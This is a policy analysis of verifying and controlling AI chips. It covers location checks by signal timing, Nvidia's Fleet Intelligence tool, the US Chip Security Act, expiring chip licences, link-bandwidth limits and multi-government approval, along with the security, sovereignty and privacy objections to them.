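Brass and Aarne estimate that a purely software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer attributes a higher estimate to their institute, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each. These estimates are hard to reconcile, but the gap may depend on how many servers the system needs and whether it can share existing ones. Cost is not a strong objection, since even $12.5 million a year is about the price of 420 GPUs at $30,000 each.

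In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ways of tracking chips. It concluded that timed signals were the cheapest, according to Infobae's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The article also calls them the hardest to evade.

The method has worked on H100s in a demonstration. According to Transformer, the demonstration used servers from Google's ordinary cloud service, which suggests that a verifier could rent landmarks instead of building them. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the technology, also cites working H100 prototypes. Neither account gives error rates or describes anyone trying to fake a location, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would catch smugglers.

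### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced a commercial version called Fleet Intelligence, which helps data-centre operators monitor the health and inventory of their GPUs. TRT World reported at the time that installation would be optional and that the software would estimate the GPUs' location using their confidential-computing features and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to support Blackwell first and was looking at ways to include the older Hopper and Ampere chips. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but declined to say whether it would help against smuggling.

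On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool will verify which chips these companies have and where the chips are, for audits by the US Commerce Department, and Nvidia will also check sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That equals about 2.5 per cent of Nvidia's estimated shipments in 2023 alone.

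A customer that depends on Nvidia for its next order has good reason to cooperate, but a shell company that plans to disappear has no such reason and can avoid the check by never connecting its chips. The site checks matter most for buyers like this. Another limitation is that Nvidia's own servers time the replies in the version it described in 2025. The Commerce Department may accept this, but an inspector from a rival state would want her own landmarks.

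### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which would have required location verification on every exported advanced AI chip within 180 days. Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored a House version and drafted it as an addition to that year's defence bill, in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, but it did not become law. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location checks.

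The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, by a vote of 42 to 0 according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) notes that the vote came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. In June, Huizenga proposed adding another version, which differs from Cotton's original in several ways, to the next defence bill through the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

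| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Text for the defence bill, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A reliable way to tell whether someone has diverted them, which could be site audits, a company's assurances or timed signals |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Reports of problems | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | The final rule may require a report when a check fails |
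| Later study of stronger measures | Within one year, including ways to verify what chips are computing | Within two years, with no mention of verifying what chips are computing |
| Adopting those measures | The Commerce Department must require any it finds appropriate | The department may require them |

The newer text uses "attestations" to mean statements by a company, not signed reports from hardware, so a company could comply without using any location feature in its chips if the department allowed it. The company must be based in the United States or be one that the department considers reliable. The department could also set different requirements for different regions, keep an optional register of exported chips, or waive the rules if they overly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security.

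Supporters say the government cannot enforce export controls without knowing where the chips go. Chairman Brian Mast says in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that the Chinese military will not get them. Cotton's bill also suggests that better tracking could justify looser controls and larger shipments to allies. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* supports the choice of methods because it leaves the details to industry.

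In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who acknowledges having no legal background, worries that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, because a firm that can predict a visit can move chips beforehand. Rehman recommends random visits, and also calculates that stronger measures might not arrive until about four years after the bill becomes law.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In July 2025, the association and other industry groups had asked Congress for a full technical review before it passed anything, arguing that the bill could cost too much and still fail to stop smuggling. In a statement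 quoted by Infobae, Nvidia called the known diversion "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already has. Critics also fear that tracking would drive foreign buyers to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do what the bill requires, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions about his account. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence has since made it hard to argue that location verification is infeasible, at least for cooperative customers with recent chips. It is still fair to object that the technology is untested, because nobody has published results from a large trial in which owners tried to cheat.

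CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), an analysis by Congress's budget office, puts the Commerce Department's costs at $12 million through 2031, mostly for ten extra staff. This doesn't settle the argument over expense, because the estimate leaves out what exporters would spend on tracking to get a licence. CBO omitted that spending because US law does not count licence conditions as mandates on business.

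By early December 2026, the bill was close to passing. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports, citing unnamed sources, that the last of the lawmakers whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the final defence package. As Eastland describes it, the bill would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet released the package's text or voted on it, but has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

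### Is a location check a back door?

China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States back-door access to secure systems. Nvidia denies this, saying that its chips contain no back doors or kill switches (which would let someone disable a chip remotely) and that both would be bad ideas.

The timing method does not require a landmark to read the chip's memory or give it any commands. The landmark sends a random number and the chip returns a signature. The signature identifies the chip, and the time it takes to arrive shows roughly how far away the chip is. Huizenga's June text also says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require kill switches, features that stop a chip from working outside an approved area, or physical changes to hardware for location checks. But the text does not forbid the department from considering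 such features under other powers.

That answers the complaint about the method, but not the one about the software. Fleet Intelligence runs inside the customer's data centre and also collects data on how the GPUs are performing. A Chinese customer would have to trust Nvidia, an American company, to ensure that the program sends back only the data it should. Nvidia could reduce this need for trust by publishing the source code with a reproducible build, although the firmware underneath would still be closed.

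Beijing also has some reason to suspect that tracking is a first step toward controlling chips remotely. Brass and Aarne discuss using location checks to slow down or disable chips in forbidden places, and Foster plans a separate bill that would require chips to have a licence to operate. If a chip only signs a random number, that exchange can't be used to switch it off, but the same secret key could also identify the chip to a licensing system.

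## Which laws and agreements would rely on these mechanisms, and who would accept them?

Export-control officials could use evidence from chips, a regulator might use it to check domestic AI companies, and rival states might use it to check each other. These uses differ in who the verifier is, what the verifier needs to know, and what happens when a chip returns no evidence.

### Export control

An exporting government needs to know where each chip is and who is using it. In the United States, the Commerce Department checks this, but much of the evidence comes through Nvidia, which runs the tracking tool and inspects sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for a cloud company that fails to comply.

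A chip keeps working even if it does not respond to a verification request. The Chip Security Act would not change this because, as Infobae points out, it would help the government find a diverted chip but not disable it. The main sanction left is to refuse to supply the owner with more chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in December 2026 that Nvidia had put Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, on a no-sale list after it was obstructed when trying to inspect some shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. But Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors that November. Nvidia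 says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and Megaspeed says it obeys export law. A no-sale list evidently does not stop a company from getting chips from other sellers. Huang told senators that smuggled chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer".

Finding out who uses a chip means asking the companies that rent it out. When US officials drafted conditions for exporting Nvidia's H200 chips to China, they wanted sellers to know who the cloud customers were and to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. According to a Semafor report relayed by Freedom Bunker, Nvidia's general counsel called the rule on cloud customers a deal-killer, and Nvidia wanted to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips. A buyer with 10,000 GPUs, like the translation firm, would need vetting under the officials' threshold but probably not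 under Nvidia's.

### Domestic regulation

A domestic regulator needs to know how much computing went into a model and how the model performed in safety tests. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company can supply some of this information, because it already records for billing which chips each customer used, for how long, and how they were connected.

The 2023 US reporting order, since revoked, also covered clusters with fast networking and more than 10^20 operations per second. At 10^15 operations per second per GPU, that is 100,000 GPUs, ten times the translation firm's stock. Ansari takes the order as evidence that such reporting is practical, but nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to cheat.

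Egan and Heim, whom Ansari cites, suggest that cloud companies count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at data or code. For a chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s at 40 per cent utilisation, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 7 million chip-hours, so a halfway warning would come at about 3.5 million. A customer could avoid the warning by splitting the run among several cloud companies, which would notice only if they shared their records. In one calculation that Ansari cites, a run of 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP is split into 58 runs of 10^22.

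Missing evidence is less of a problem here than in the other settings, because the regulator has the legal power to demand the records or fine the company, and a cloud company can suspend the customer's account. The translation firm owns its servers, so it has no cloud account to suspend, and the regulator would have to visit.

### An agreement between rival states

Rival states need the most evidence, because each has to check that the other's declarations are accurate and complete and that the other is following the rules. The verifier would be the other state or an international body, and neither could fine a government for a missing report.

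Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties show what an AI inspection body might do. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of its member states and cannot switch off a reactor remotely. The body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention can carry out challenge inspections in response to a specific suspicion. An AI agreement could copy this by limiting how long a chip may go without reporting before inspectors can visit it. Chips would be harder to detect at a border than nuclear material because they do not set off radiation sensors.

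Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often replace technology that isn't ready. They say most of the technical methods they reviewed need years of research, but they think states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to start very soon, provided they had the political will to let inspectors in.

### Licences that expire

Inspectors can report a violation but can't stop it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares enforcement to an employer withholding income tax before a worker is paid, and verification to an audit that looks for underpayment afterwards. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would prevent forbidden training runs.

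One of these controls is offline licensing, which Kulp and colleagues at RAND described in 2024. A chip needs a signed licence, and if the owner lets it expire, the chip falls to about 1 per cent of its normal performance. Renewal could work as in Petrie's security blocks, which stop a chip when its usage allowance runs out. As Ansari summarises the design, the chip generates a random number and the licensing authority signs a licence for that number, so the owner cannot use the same licence twice. The chip then checks the signature with a public key fixed in its permanent memory and tops up the allowance.

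With licensing, an owner who does not respond loses the use of the chip, so the verifier no longer has to guess why a chip has not replied. To keep using a chip, a smuggler would have to obtain license renewals or break the mechanism.

If all 10,000 of the firm's GPUs lost their licences and fell back to 1 per cent of full speed, together they would still match 100 licensed GPUs. If they could work together efficiently at that speed, they would break the limit in MIRI's draft treaty within months, but would take more than three years to reach the EU's threshold. An agreement would therefore have to set the fallback level according to its own limit and the number of chips in one place.

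Intel already sells a service similar to hardware-enforced licensing for AI chips, called Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for paying customers. But Intel's customers are not states with chip laboratories, which could try to break the lock, and Ansari rates the licensing of AI chips this way as still needing research and development.

Representative Foster plans to introduce his licensing bill in 2027. It would require a licence check before an advanced GPU could connect, according to Newsroom America. If the network enforced this rather than the chip, the check would miss a cluster that never goes online.

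### Limits on fast links

Another proposal from Kulp and colleagues, the fixed set, limits which chips can work together. Chips in an approved group have fast links to one another and only slow links to everything else. The US Commerce Department once asked for comments on limiting communication outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte per second per chip, compared with 900 within a group of H100s joined by NVLink. Today's chips have the fast links but no mechanism to enforce the limit on communication outside the group.

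Distributed training makes it doubtful that such a limit would work for long. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. In one run, called INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At two bytes per weight, a full set of updates for a model with 10 billion weights is 20 gigabytes:

20 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte per second = 20 seconds

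Even if the whole group shared a single link at the proposed limit, the exchange would take less than 1 per cent of the time between synchronisations. A model with a trillion weights would need about 33 minutes, which would still fit between synchronisations. A limit of 1 megabyte per second, closer to the text-only link that Scher and Thiergart have in mind, would lengthen the exchange from 20 seconds to five and a half hours.

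Nobody yet knows whether training with so little communication can produce models as good as the best ones, and no one has published a bandwidth limit that would block frontier training without harming scientific computing. Al Ramiah and colleagues include fixed sets in their plan, but in a passage Ansari quotes, they call the long-term usefulness of link limits "increasingly questionable".

### Approval by several governments

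If one government signs all the licences, it can stop everyone else's chips. Several researchers have therefore proposed that a large training run, or the licence for a chip, should require signatures from all or most of a group of governments. Ansari compares this to the rule that two people must act together to launch a nuclear weapon.

The number of signatures required greatly affects how often approvals are late. Suppose there are five governments and each fails to sign on time in 2 per cent of cases, independently of the others. If all five must sign, about 10 per cent of approvals will be late (1 − 0.98^5). If any three are enough, only about one in 13,000 will be. But three governments could then approve a run that the other two think dangerous, or combine to withhold licences from a rival. The failures would not be independent, because allies would tend to refuse together.

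No prototype of this mechanism exists. Ansari lists unsettled questions, including who holds the keys, who chooses the governments, and what happens to a run when a government doesn't respond. Of the 20 mechanisms in the review, this is the only one Ansari rates "speculative", the lowest rating, in every form.

### Are the mechanisms ready?

The review uses a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means a working system or prototype exists, and "near-term" means the remaining work is engineering. "Requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means there is only a concept. Ansari assigned the ratings from published work, without surveying experts, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

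Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least ready. Domestic regulation can largely use cloud records and customer identity checks. A treaty would depend on six core mechanisms: on-chip metering, proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches, physical inspection, and controls on the chipmaking supply chain. The first four require R&D, but inspectors can visit data centres now and governments already restrict chipmaking equipment. The finding therefore applies more strongly to chip-based verification than to treaties in general.

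Some of the ratings look different beside newer work.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating in April 2026 | Other evidence | How the rating holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed location checks by software | Near-term | Nvidia says its tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, as CBS News reports | Too cautious for willing customers; untested against cheats |
| Recognising training from hardware readings | Deployable with cooperative owners, near-term against evasive ones | Rahman and Tajdari detected 43 to 87 per cent of the disguises designed by insiders | Fair |
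| Power monitoring | Deployable for coarse detection | Probes recognised training on single GPUs, but Kimpson and colleagues could not rule out large amounts of hidden work | Too cautious about the kind of work, too hopeful about the amount |
| Attestation of AI work | Requires R&D | Google ran an attested test of a commercial model; Chuang and colleagues forged CPU reports | Too cautious for a test on a neutral machine, fair for a hostile owner |
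| On-chip metering | Requires R&D | Nobody has built a secure meter | Fair |

Ansari's rating for attestation is based partly on an outdated claim that GPU confidential computing cannot yet handle several GPUs at once. Nvidia supports it across eight GPUs on a Blackwell server. The rating also conflicts with Ansari's discussion of domestic regulation, which counts attestation among the mechanisms that are deployable or near-term.

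### The chips already sold

Aarne, Fist and Withers estimate that developing on-chip mechanisms and getting the new chips into wide use would take five and a half to eight years in total. If the work began at the start of 2027, it would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

The delay matters because governments can demand new features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. In Ansari's pessimistic case, new factories in restricted countries and improvements in distributed training erode that leverage by about 2032, while in the optimistic case it lasts until about 2036. These dates are rough judgements, but in the pessimistic case even the fastest schedule would be slightly too late.

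Chips sold before then would have no licence check, and they would still provide a lot of computing capacity even as new chips reduced their share of the total. Suppose the world's capacity doubles every year and every new chip has the check. After four years, chips without it would provide a sixteenth of the total, which is as much as the whole world has now, apart from chips that have worn out. Better algorithms would also let the old chips train more capable models than they can today.

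An agreement made before the new chips spread would therefore need another way to control the old ones. Scher and Thiergart want governments to start gathering existing chips into fewer places, tracking them, and doing early work on equipment that inspectors could add to them. Al Ramiah and colleagues would combine hardware controls with a global chip registry and identity checks on buyers. Inspectors could at least use the registry to identify which chips lack a licence check.

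### Would a licence be a security hole?

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer wrote that building back doors and kill switches into chips "would be a gift to hackers", according to Freedom Bunker. Nvidia's lobbyists also told congressional staff that location tracking would create security weaknesses. That claim is hard to support if the chip only signs a random number, but the objection to kill switches is much stronger.

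Supporters of the Chip Security Act can reply that it does not require a kill switch. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that would prohibit features that could disable a chip without due process, but the June 2026 text does not rule them out. Supporters of Foster's licensing bill could not make the same reply.

Expiring licences are somewhat safer than a remote "off" command. A hacker who broke into the licensing authority could not stop any chip immediately, because each would run until its licence expired. But the hacker could block renewals, and if the authority took longer to recover than the licences lasted, all users, including hospitals and banks, could lose their computing. Longer licences would protect owners better from such an attack, but would also let a smuggler use a stolen chip for longer.

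Anyone with a leaked signing key could license any chip, and if the matching public key were fixed in a chip's silicon, the chip's owner could not replace it. According to Ansari, Petrie also lists quantum computers as a long-term threat to the signatures. A licensing scheme would need keys it could retire, which would complicate a part of the chip that designers want to keep small.

### Who would hold the switch?

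For many countries, the problem with remote disablement is political. The United States and its allies dominate advanced chipmaking, so an American licence requirement would give Washington power over computing in countries that had no say in the rules. Ansari expects importing states to resist this even if the engineering is sound. Petrie and colleagues expect similar resistance to chips that check compliance automatically, partly because countries would see them as violating their sovereignty.

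The usual answer is to require several governments to sign. This may satisfy those governments, but it offers little to the rest. Ansari cites work by Lehdonvirta and colleagues on what they call "Compute Desert" countries, which have few prospects of influencing AI through control of computing. A country with no chips to bargain with would probably not be among the signers.

China's public statements give little idea of what it would accept. Its cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about back doors. The Israeli news site Ynet reports in *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* that, after allegations that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese spy, state media quoted a foreign ministry spokesman who dismissed them as "baseless speculation" and accused Washington of using the affair as a pretext. He was answering an accusation of espionage, so his reply does not show how Beijing would respond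 to an offer of checks on both sides.

### Surveillance

Cloud records, registries and chip logs all reveal something about how people use computers. Sastry and colleagues, cited by Ansari, warn that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a chip registry, and that monitoring could leak commercial and strategic secrets.

Egan and Heim propose a counting scheme that addresses privacy concerns by recording chip-hours rather than customers' data. Attestation also addresses them, because a regulator can check a program's hash without reading the messages the program handles. Both methods have drawbacks. A chip-hour total, for example, doesn't distinguish a training run from a busy month of translation, so an inspector who needs to tell them apart has to collect more data. The best compromise is probably to collect totals from everyone and details only from the few customers near a threshold.

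### Lost sales and rival chipmakers

Chip companies also fear losing business. Southeast Asia matters more here than China, where they have little left to lose. Nvidia said in August 2026 that its revenue from sales to Chinese data centres was near zero. On 17 November the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which Nvidia had warned could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Tracking might reduce the loss from these limits if it led officials to allow sales they would otherwise block.

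Yoon and colleagues modelled export controls as a game between two countries and found that very strict rules can speed up the other country's own innovation, while lenient ones encourage evasion. Ansari reports disagreement about China's progress, with one author placing it generations behind in key chipmaking equipment and another seeing its chips approach recent Western designs. If the second author is right, a licence check in American chips would cover a shrinking share of the world's computing.

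Industry groups also want location checks validated "at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires them. CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at global scale without deploying it. For data centres with no outside connection, CAIS Action Fund points to on-site audits, which the bill allows as an alternative. Reuters reported, citing two sources, that Google already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres for security. This is little evidence that tracking would work against smugglers, because Google has no reason to falsify the location of its own chips. A trial on a few thousand chips, with some owners paid to cheat, would answer the fair part of the industry's objection without requiring global deployment.

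### Who is asking for verification?

In late 2026, the clearest demand comes from the US Congress and concerns exports. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told reporters in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China (*To Track or Not to Track*, The Wire China). On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The Chip Security Act has bipartisan support, as does the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a larger role in changes to export rules.

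Demand for checks on American companies is less organised. Newsroom America reports growing opposition to AI and a lawsuit by advocacy groups seeking to make five leading developers stop their work. It also reports that technology executives went to the White House five weeks before the midterm elections to endorse President Trump's "Super Intelligence" agenda. If a court or a new law ordered a halt, officials would need much of the same evidence as a treaty inspector, though they could get it with a search warrant.

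Proposals for international agreements were still concepts or in early negotiation when Ansari reviewed them in April 2026. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, say they do not assume the political will exists. The mood in the Senate suggests why. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened the December hearing by saying that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Senators who share this view will readily vote to track American chips abroad, but are unlikely to invite Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

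Export controls and an agreement also conflict. Scher and Thiergart observe that if export controls and good security kept the United States well ahead, it could govern the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least for a time, and might not need an agreement. Concentrating chips in fewer countries would also leave fewer governments to persuade. But a Chinese government that cannot buy the best chips has little reason to let foreigners count the ones it has, unless the United States opens its own data centres on the same terms.
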